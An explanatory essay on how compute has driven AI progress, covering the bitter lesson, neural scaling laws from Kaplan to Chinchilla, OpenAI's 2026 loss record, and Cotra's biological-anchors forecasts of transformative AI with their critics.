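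Hardware's contribution is easier to estimate for chess, because people have run the same program on different hardware. In Grace's figures, doubling the number of machines adds 30 to 60 Elo points, or 100 to 200 points for a tenfold increase. Thompson and colleagues' line gives 242, probably because it includes some of the improvement in software. They found that the computing power of chess programs grew 38 per cent a year and their ratings rose by about 38 points a year. At 100 to 200 points per tenfold increase, hardware contributed 14 to 28 of those points, or roughly two fifths to three quarters. This calculation is rough, since the gain from extra hardware shrinks as programs get stronger, but the result is closer to Grace's estimate of about half than to 88 per cent.

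### Do large language models follow the lesson?

AI researchers often cite the bitter lesson as a reason to build larger language models, and some take it to support the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging known kinds of network will produce general intelligence with few new ideas. Sutton is much less sure. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects them to run out of such text and systems that learn from their own experience to outperform them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

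Patel asked why researchers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton replied that in every earlier case they could also have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later. He said this had always turned out badly in practice, perhaps because people became locked into their first approach. He described the bitter lesson as "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

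In the Sequoia interview, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. The description is fair, but it shows how hard the lesson is to test. Either outcome can be counted as support for it, since language models could keep winning because of computation or lose to systems that learn from experience because they rely on human knowledge. Sutton also has a stake in the second outcome, because he co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems.

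So far, Patel's route has worked better than Sutton expected. Training language models further with reinforcement learning has made them better at mathematics and programming. Sutton accepted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, such as finding a proof, but thought the physical world was different because a system there has to learn the consequences of its actions. In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel predicted that language models would reach human-level AI first and then build successors based on Sutton's vision.

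Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, accepted much of the criticism. In an essay that MarketNews reposted, he found it amusing that Sutton doubted whether language models followed the bitter lesson, and agreed that their training data are finite and come from people. According to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025), he conceded that the best models do not come from one clean algorithm that simply improves with more computation. People shape them at every stage, from choosing the text to designing the rewards.

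But Karpathy did not think Sutton's favourite examples showed that a system could do without human knowledge. AlphaZero learned from scratch, but board games are closed worlds with fixed rules. Sutton also points to animals, and told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy answers that animals do not start from nothing, because evolution has already given them much of their ability. If he is right, human text may substitute for what evolution gave the squirrel, and a system that had to learn everything from its own experience could need far more compute than today's language models.

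## What do scaling laws show about compute, and what do they leave out?

Sutton argued that methods that can use more computation eventually outperform others, but he didn't say how much a method gains from ten times as much computation. Other researchers had already begun to measure this for neural networks. They trained the same kind of network at many scales, plotted the errors and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law. After 2020 these formulas became a main argument for spending more on compute, because a company could use them to predict a model's error before paying to train it.

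### What more data buys

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese technology company Baidu ran an early and unusually broad study, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained leading networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, starting with a small fraction of each dataset and about doubling the data at each step. At every step they searched for the network size that performed best. The experiments used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

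In all four fields the error followed a power law:

error = a × m^b

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and b is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. For translation b was about −0.128, so ten times the data cut the error by about a quarter, and halving it took about 225 times the data. Existing theory mostly predicted a b of −0.5 or −1, which would have meant that four times or twice the data was enough to halve the error. Nobody could explain the measured values, which ranged across the four fields from −0.07, where halving the error took about 20,000 times the data, to −0.35, where it took about 7 times.

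Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. On the translation curve, a design that makes 10 per cent fewer errors gives the same improvement as about 2.3 times as much data, whether the dataset is small or large. On this evidence, a new idea brings a fixed proportional gain, although these gains accumulate if a field finds a new idea every year. Hestness and colleagues concluded that progress in design depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas collecting data and building larger computers were lower-risk ways to improve a product.

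### Kaplan's advice: make the model bigger

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which also measured how a model's loss changes with model size and training compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over every token in the test text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 10 per cent would score 2.30.

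Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowered loss by about 11 per cent. The network's proportions, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference within a wide range.

They also worked out how to divide a budget. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Someone with ten times the compute can train a bigger model, or train on more text, or do some of both. Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using only 1.8 times as many tokens. Companies largely did so. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model 530 billion, yet all three learned from roughly 300 billion tokens.

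### Chinchilla's advice: use more text

Two years later a team at DeepMind decided that these models were far too large for their training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. The second term is the penalty for having a limited number of parameters and the third the penalty for limited training. The fitted values were:

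L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For Gopher, the size penalty is about 0.05 and the data penalty about 0.25. Most of the avoidable loss therefore came from too little training text, and adding parameters could lower the predicted loss by at most about 0.05. With a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, the penalties become 0.08 and 0.16, and the predicted loss falls from 1.99 to 1.94 for about the same compute.

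The best split for any compute budget can be found by substituting D = C / 6N into the formula and finding the N that minimizes the loss. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, so a hundred times the compute calls for about ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters then barely changes with scale. In practice the ratio was about 20. By this standard GPT-3 should have had about 3.7 trillion training tokens, twelve times as many as it got.

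Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how the best model size grows with compute, and got similar exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues' figure was 0.73. Much of the disagreement came from how the training runs were scheduled. The adjustments to a model's weights shrink during training on a planned schedule, and a run does best if the schedule ends when the run does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run. When they read off the loss partway through, the adjustments were still too large, so the model looked worse than one whose schedule had been planned to finish there. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

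DeepMind then trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6 per cent against Gopher's 60.0. Professional-level forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run. The comparison was imperfect because DeepMind had also changed the optimiser, slightly altered how it split text into tokens, and adjusted the mix of sources, and because it had only two large runs to compare. But DeepMind had used the formula to predict the improvement before training the model, which is a much harder test than fitting a curve to old results.

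Chinchilla complicates the use of scaling laws to credit compute alone, because its improvement came from a better way to use the same compute. The field's most careful forecast of how to scale had been wrong for two years because of the training schedule used in its experiments.

The advice has since changed again, because 20 tokens per parameter minimises only the compute used in training. A small model trained for much longer takes more compute to train than it needs to, but less each time somebody uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models deliberately overtrained. According to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the leading models are now up to 100 times overtrained by Chinchilla's standard, which would be around 2,000 tokens per parameter.

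### Diminishing returns, worked through

Suppose a company starts with Chinchilla and increases its compute tenfold three times, dividing each increase equally between parameters and tokens. The formula gives the following losses. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the actual next token.

| Training compute, Chinchilla = 1 | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from previous row | Probability of the right token |
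|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – | 14.4% |
| 10 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 | 15.5% |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 per cent of the remaining avoidable loss, so each reduces the loss by less than the one before. Even infinite compute would raise the probability only to 18.5 per cent. The bottom row lies far outside the range of the experiments. The constants are also less certain than their three decimal places suggest, since the three methods' estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget range from 40 to 70 billion parameters.

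xAI used roughly a thousand times Chinchilla's compute for Grok 4. In the table, that increase corresponds to an improvement of two and a half percentage points. Yet the models of 2025 could write working software and solve competition mathematics, which Chinchilla could not. Either very small improvements in loss bring large improvements in ability, or most of the difference between those models came from things the formula leaves out. Supporters of scaling usually give the first explanation.

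### From loss to intelligence

Gwern wrote the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* in 2020, just after OpenAI published GPT-3. GPT-3 was over a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but had much the same design. Yet it could pick up a new task, such as unscrambling words, from a few examples in its instructions, though nobody had trained it to do that.

The essay also explains why predicting text should lead to intelligence. A model first learns which words are common, then grammar, then facts. After that, it can lower its loss further only by getting the hard cases right, such as a word that depends on which character in a story knows a secret, or on whether an argument is valid. These cases are so rare that getting them right barely lowers the average loss, so on this view the last few hundredths of loss are the most valuable. Gwern concluded that once researchers have a design that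 scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict the data.

GPT-3 had a similar effect on Andrej Karpathy. In 2024 he recalled that around 2011 progress in AI had felt limited mainly by algorithms, and he was not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger. After GPT-3 he knew exactly what he would do with one, because a larger model would get better at many practical tasks. "Better algorithms become a bonus, not a necessity", he said, though he added that this might not last forever.

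His memory of 2011 fits badly with the claim that a lack of hardware was then holding back neural networks, since people who are short of something usually know it. But the next year Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton found a use for faster processors, with a kind of network that had existed since the 1980s. A field can be short of compute while most of its members believe it is short of ideas, if few of them are working on the methods that would benefit from more compute. The reverse is also possible, so what researchers felt in 2020 is no better evidence than what they felt in 2011.

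Scaling laws relate a model's loss to its size and data. The scaling hypothesis goes well beyond them because it is about intelligence, which is not in the formula. Connecting loss to intelligence requires an assumption about which abilities come with which loss, and the scaling laws don't include one. When OpenAI published its loss figures in 2026, Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

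Lower loss usually goes with better performance. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic, where one would hope to see the reasoning that Gwern expected from the last few hundredths of loss. Chance may explain those results, since some of the tests are short. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a stronger counterexample. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning, which the formula does not cover, accounts for much of the difference.

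A scaling law is also specific to a particular model design, training method and body of text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the DeepMind study, cites a finding that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is lower with better data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's compute budget, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a best size of 40 billion parameters with one dataset and 73 billion with another. This second example is weaker evidence because the two estimates also came from different fitting methods, which disagreed almost as much on a single dataset.

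Changing the whole recipe matters far more. The AI company Magic reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, or around half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. A curve fitted in 2020 may have been accurate for the old recipe, but it could not show how much compute a given ability would require six years later.

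### Sutskever's return to research

Ilya Sutskever, who worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, did as much as anyone to put scaling into practice. In November 2025 he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that scaling was no longer the main source of progress. He divided the history of deep learning into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research, this time with big computers.

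He gave several reasons. The text available for pretraining is finite. He also doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, though it would improve them. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. They do very well on difficult tests but make elementary mistakes in ordinary work, and they need vastly more examples than people do. He did not think a larger training run of the same kind would fix this. He said companies had preferred scaling because they knew it would bring some return, while research might bring none. Baidu's researchers had recommended scaling for much the same reason in 2017.

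Sutskever added that good ideas had not needed the largest computers of their day. AlexNet used two graphics cards, and the experiments behind the Transformer used a few dozen at most. This is true, but it is easier to see in hindsight, because many other ideas looked good on a few cards and then stopped helping at scale. He also has a stake in this claim because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has much less compute than its largest rivals and needs ideas to matter more.

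The case for continued scaling can hold even if bigger models aren't enough on their own. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026), argues that most of the seemingly separate techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Raschka similarly argues that pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets it use that knowledge. If they are right, reinforcement learning and better software around the model will achieve more when the pretrained model is stronger. Improving how models are designed and trained is also no argument against scaling them. Patel and Han argue that research on model design helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, since big training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or slow down severely.

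*GPT 4.5* gives notes on a discussion at OpenAI in which one speaker took the optimistic view that researchers can predict a model's loss on unseen text, and that a lower loss "means greater intelligence". The claim that loss is predictable is well supported, but the link between loss and intelligence is an observation about the models OpenAI had built so far.

### The loss record of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on code from its own private codebase. This code is a good test because the models cannot have seen it in training. At first the results seem to confirm Sutskever's view. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

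The loss then began to fall faster. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by about 0.156 a year after it. The size of the change depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives the range as four to ten times faster. This acceleration doesn't fit a power law with steadily growing compute, under which each further increase should lower the loss by less. Either OpenAI's compute for pretraining jumped, or its recipe improved unusually fast, or both.

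The way loss was measured may explain some of the break. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, and longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for the change, the graph understates progress in the flat years. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's whole shape was an artefact. OpenAI has acknowledged that the sample of code is small.

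A more basic puzzle is that the models did not suddenly improve seven times as fast. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor a similar index from METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and Denain work, shows a break at the same time. Techkoll reports a possible explanation from three other METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. They think models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning before an answer. Improving that skill can raise test scores without changing the loss. If OpenAI mostly improved its models' use of output until 2025 and mostly improved the pretrained model in 2026, overall performance could have risen fairly steadily throughout.

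Independent evidence supports the first half of this claim. The Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster when reasoning models appeared, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern in two of three other measures. The measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. The remaining measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

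The loss itself may have fallen faster because OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed scaling and research, as already mentioned. gw thinks this duller explanation should be the "null hypothesis to beat", and faults METR for leaving it out. Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's reckoning, five or six months then passed before GPT-6.2's pretraining, and the largest runs usually take three or four, so OpenAI had time to use idle computing capacity for further, larger runs. The faster fall could instead be the beginning of a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, which Lorica reports Pachocki expects as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

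The timing fits this explanation well. If OpenAI was only catching up, the fall in loss should soon slow to roughly its average rate from 2022 to late 2026, a little under 0.05 a year. There is no reason for it to slow down if AI-assisted research is the main cause.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, answered Pachocki in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat. This roughly fits the idea that the sharp bend in OpenAI's curve came from a delay that Anthropic never had, but that delay wouldn't explain the milder acceleration at Anthropic. The two companies also used different test data, so nobody can compare the curves point by point.

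Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But according to Techkoll, he reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased models' capabilities while hardly changing their loss.

The LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024, applies the same idea to Anthropic's capability scores, which started to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's scores had made a similar jump in 2024, probably because of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and Anthropic may have got the same boost a year later. Many people credited AI coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's. If both companies sped up once, for the same reason, then AI progress as a whole did not speed up twice.

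In an October 2026 report, Google DeepMind credited its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to more compute. So scaling was evidently still improving models when Sutskever declared its age over, and his forecast looks too pessimistic, particularly about pretraining. His claim that research would matter again holds up better, since even the most mundane account of what happened next includes the two years of research that went into Spud. It is still unclear how much that research contributed. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's graph redrawn with training compute instead of the date on the horizontal axis. OpenAI has not published those figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from bigger runs and how much from a better training recipe.

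## How did compute become the basis of newer AI forecasts?

Moravec and Kurzweil had forecast when computers would match the brain's speed, but they had not estimated how much compute it would take to train a machine to think. By 2020 that omission was hard to overlook, because OpenAI had used roughly a trillion times as much compute to train GPT-3 as the model needed to write one token. OpenAI's scaling laws also gave forecasters a rough way to estimate the training compute of much larger models.

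Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used those laws in a long 2020 report on what she called biological anchors. She asked when an AI project could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies together would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

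### From running a brain to training one

Cotra kept Moravec's assumption that the brain is the best available evidence of how much computation intelligence requires. But the brain's computing power is measured per second, and she needed the total computation for a training run, so she had to decide what in nature corresponds to training. It could be a childhood or the whole of evolution. She considered six candidates, which Epoch AI described in a 2022 guide to her report, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

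| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It takes about what a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network learns from examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | The model runs at the brain's speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Examples last from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
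| Long-horizon network | Examples last from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | It takes about what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | It takes far more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word it is about a second. For running a research project it could be months. The three network anchors multiply this by two other numbers:

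training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Yudkowsky quotes the central values as 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 10¹³ examples, for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If each example lasts nine hours, training would take about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra used wide ranges instead of single values, and her median for the medium-horizon anchor was ten times higher. A computer running at Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would need about ten trillion years to complete that training run.

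The highest and lowest estimates in her table both relied heavily on judgement. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a nematode worm and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. For the lifetime anchor, she calculated about 10²⁷ FLOP but thought this too low, because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing a strategy game, had a substantial chance of being transformative. She raised the median tenfold and gave the anchor little weight.

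### From a quantity of compute to a date

Three trends then close the gap between the compute a model needs and the compute a project can afford:

- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differs between anchors.
- The price of compute halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after a millionfold fall.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025, then doubles every two years until it reaches 1 per cent of the largest economy's output.

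For each year, Cotra multiplied the budget by the FLOP a dollar would buy, adjusted the result for better algorithms, and looked up the probability that this much compute would be enough. Treating each anchor as a single number and adding the weights from the smallest anchor up gives a total of 30 per cent at the genome anchor and 60 per cent at the medium-horizon one. The odds are therefore roughly even once a project can afford the equivalent of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

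Cotra's full calculation gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the alternative settings she also published. Her conservative settings gave a 2 per cent chance by 2036, and her aggressive settings gave 45 per cent.

A simple version of the calculation shows which inputs matter. Suppose the largest affordable run in 2020 was GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and the requirement was 3 × 10³⁴, a gap of eleven factors of ten. If affordable compute multiplies by g every year and the requirement halves every h years, the two meet after

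11 ÷ (log₁₀ g + 0.301 ÷ h) years.

Cotra's long-run trends in price and spending give a yearly growth factor, g, of about 1.87. The table compares that with the fivefold yearly growth Epoch AI has measured for large language models.

| Required compute halves every | Crossing date, affordable compute growing 1.87× a year | Crossing date, growing 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 2048 | 2033 |
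| 16 months | 2042 | 2032 |
| 8 months | 2035 | 2030 |

Cutting the halving time from 30 months to 8, about the rate later studies found for language models, brings the date forward by 13 years in the slow column and about four in the fast one. The speed of algorithmic progress matters less when the compute budget grows faster. The first entry is close to Cotra's median, though the example leaves out her early jump in spending and her limits on the trends, which would shift the date in opposite directions.

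An error in the estimated compute requirement changes the forecast date less. If the model needs ten times more compute than expected, the date in the first row is 2.6 years later with slow growth and 1.2 years later with fast growth. Moravec's forecast was also less sensitive to this kind of error.

### The 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI earlier, to 2040. She raised her estimate of the chance that it arrives by 2036 from about 15 per cent to 35 per cent.

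Her most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly automate the rest. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a scientist does at a computer. A model for AI research might also learn mainly from short examples, since code is plentiful and a program's quality is quick to check. She also added an anchor for something close to a much larger GPT-3, and noted that her figure for how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. In the simple model, that last correction shortens the forecast by under three years.

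These changes did not include a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress. In the comments on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader who had heard that newer data suggested efficiency doubled every year asked whether Ajeya Cotra still assumed a doubling every two and a half years.

Following OpenAI, Cotra had assumed that a model with N parameters needs training data in proportion to N^0.8. DeepMind's Chinchilla result implied that data should grow in proportion to N. Because she had fixed the model at brain size, she took this as a sign that training would need more data than she had thought. But DeepMind had found a way to reach a given loss with less compute, which should not make the forecast later. One commenter suggested dropping the assumption of a brain-sized model. A person cannot double the data they learn from without living twice as long, so brains may be larger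 than would be ideal if data were plentiful, and a much smaller network trained on more data might match them. This is a fair criticism of the anchors, since even a perfect measurement of the brain would not determine the size of the model.

### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky's argument against forecasting from the brain has five steps:

1. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Only the first of these has a graph.
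2. The brain cannot supply the missing numbers, because AI will use computation in a very different way. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.
3. Knowledge accumulates, so the computing power required falls. It falls mostly because people find different methods, and a smooth halving of the cost of today's method does not describe that.
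4. An estimate based on today's method is therefore likely to be too high, by an amount nobody can calculate.
5. Forecasters arrive at about 30 years regardless. Yudkowsky calls this Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, and Cotra's median of 2050 fits it exactly.

The comparison with watts proves less than he wanted. Nobody has found a formula that predicts a model's error from its power consumption, but scaling laws do predict it from training compute. That is a good reason to make forecasts in FLOP, but not to think the required number is 3 × 10³⁴, because the scaling laws do not include brains.

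His historical test of the third step was better. If the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, researchers using the methods of 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, released in 2019, with about twice its compute. Researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He found both conclusions absurd. He used them to argue that a halving time is the wrong concept, but they support a much shorter halving time equally well.

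Yudkowsky also doubted that Cotra's imagined model would work. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stop improving at around the level one would expect of a GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but companies also changed their designs and added reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested his exact claim. He gave mixture-of-experts, in which only part of a network processes each token, as an example of a new technique that could upset the forecast, though he said he did not expect it to succeed. Several leading models, including DeepSeek-V3, now use it, which supports his broader argument even though he was wrong about the technique.

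### Karnofsky and Shulman reply

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had mistaken a bound for a prediction. He had argued for reading the forecast as a bound in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If training one enormous network would work, however wastefully, and somebody can afford to do it by 2050, then somebody will probably have built transformative AI by then, either that way or by a cheaper route. New methods can only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's third step does not undermine the bound.

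This argument works only if the wasteful method would eventually produce AI. Yudkowsky called that assumption tentative and probably false, while Karnofsky called a slightly modified version tentative and probably true. In his own dialogue, Yudkowsky had already conceded some justice in a related complaint, that he could hardly maintain both that the method might never work and that its dates were predictably too late. He instead said that the estimate was uninformative and that, separately, he expected AI sooner.

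Cotra's own text, which Karnofsky quotes, weakens his defence. She agreed that unforeseen methods made her dates too late, but thought other obstacles might make them too early. She recommended treating the result as "a rough central estimate", which is how readers who took 2050 as her best guess treated it.

Karnofsky did not think the comparison with Moravec was damaging. He argued that if human-level AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, then Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressively good for a technology nobody knew how to build. Karnofsky took those dates from Yudkowsky's essay, but Moravec actually gave later dates for intelligent machines, which make the forecast look even better. In response to Platt's law, Karnofsky said that his own median was 40 years away, and that he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative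 AI within 15 years.

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on compute with evidence about what had driven progress so far. He cited experiments that vary compute while holding the method fixed, and data on how well compute and labour predict the results of individual papers. He also pointed to shocks to hardware, such as the end of the period when smaller transistors could run faster without using more power, and the arrival of graphics cards that could do general calculations. Such shocks have little to do with ideas in AI, so if progress speeds up or slows down after one, hardware is the likely cause. Shulman concluded that hardware had contributed more than software, particularly if one credits hardware with the software ideas it made possible.

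That last condition matters a lot, and so does the choice of benchmark. Paul Christiano had commissioned a comparison between the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship and a modern one. With modern software, a team could have won in 1995 with about 50 times less compute. With modern hardware, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less. Hardware looks far more important by this measure, but Christiano pointed out that software looks more important if the goal is to reach the standard of 2015, because the old program could not get there on any practical amount of hardware.

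The alignment researcher Mark Xu offered the explanation that each algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mainly extend this range, so performance keeps rising with compute as before. Vanessa Kosoy asked why the same relation between compute and performance should hold from one algorithm to the next. Cotra's forecast depends on something like this relation holding, since she expressed all future progress as a multiple of 2020's compute.

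### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's trends follow a fixed schedule, regardless of what AI can do in the meantime. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, built a compute-centric model in which the trends respond to progress. Useful AI attracts investment, which pays for more chips and research. Research makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient, which increases effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of human work, including research on chips and algorithms, and the cycle speeds up. Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from automating a small share of work to automating all of it, a period forecasters call takeoff.

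The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that these changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. A feedback loop that starts late has a limited effect on the date, but a much larger effect on how sudden the last stage is. In the example above, with the slow column and a 30-month halving time, doubling the speed of all three trends from 2040 onwards moves the crossing only from 2048 to 2044.

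### Which inputs were wrong?

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with data and projections from Epoch AI, and Alexander applies most of the comparison to Cotra as well. The table adds the correction Cotra made herself.

| Input | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | 30% a year | 200% a year |
| Growth in spending, fall in price | – | Both fairly close |
| Longer training runs | Left out | A further source of growth |
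| Compute per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ FLOP | Nearly 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Effective compute, total growth | 3.6× a year | 10.7× a year |

The forecast was built around compute and was roughly right about its growth, but it was badly wrong about algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall in the last row on a logarithmic scale. That share uses Crox's estimate that training compute actually grew 3.6-fold a year. With Epoch AI's current estimate of fivefold, the share falls to about three fifths.

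Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time for a transformative model because researchers could not yet work directly towards one, as they had with the AlexNet benchmark, and because it might require progress on several separate problems. Her reasons were sensible, but the adjustment moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was also an easy target by then, and later work found much faster gains on harder targets. Cotra had told readers that, of the four main parts of her model, she had spent "the least time thinking about algorithmic progress".

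Two critics had already identified weaknesses in Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that an elaborate model could depend on one or two numbers, and added almost in passing that the algorithmic forecast deserved little trust. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, expected faster algorithmic progress and objected that Cotra had used single values for the trends instead of ranges. As a result, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to the early dates that many forecasters now expect.

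Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. The simple calculation moves similarly, from 2040 at 3.6-fold growth to 2031 at 10.7-fold. Alexander counts this as a success for the method because correcting a couple of inputs produces a date that fits current opinion, though that is a weak test. Transformative AI has not arrived, and by Cotra's demanding definition even 2050 could still be right.

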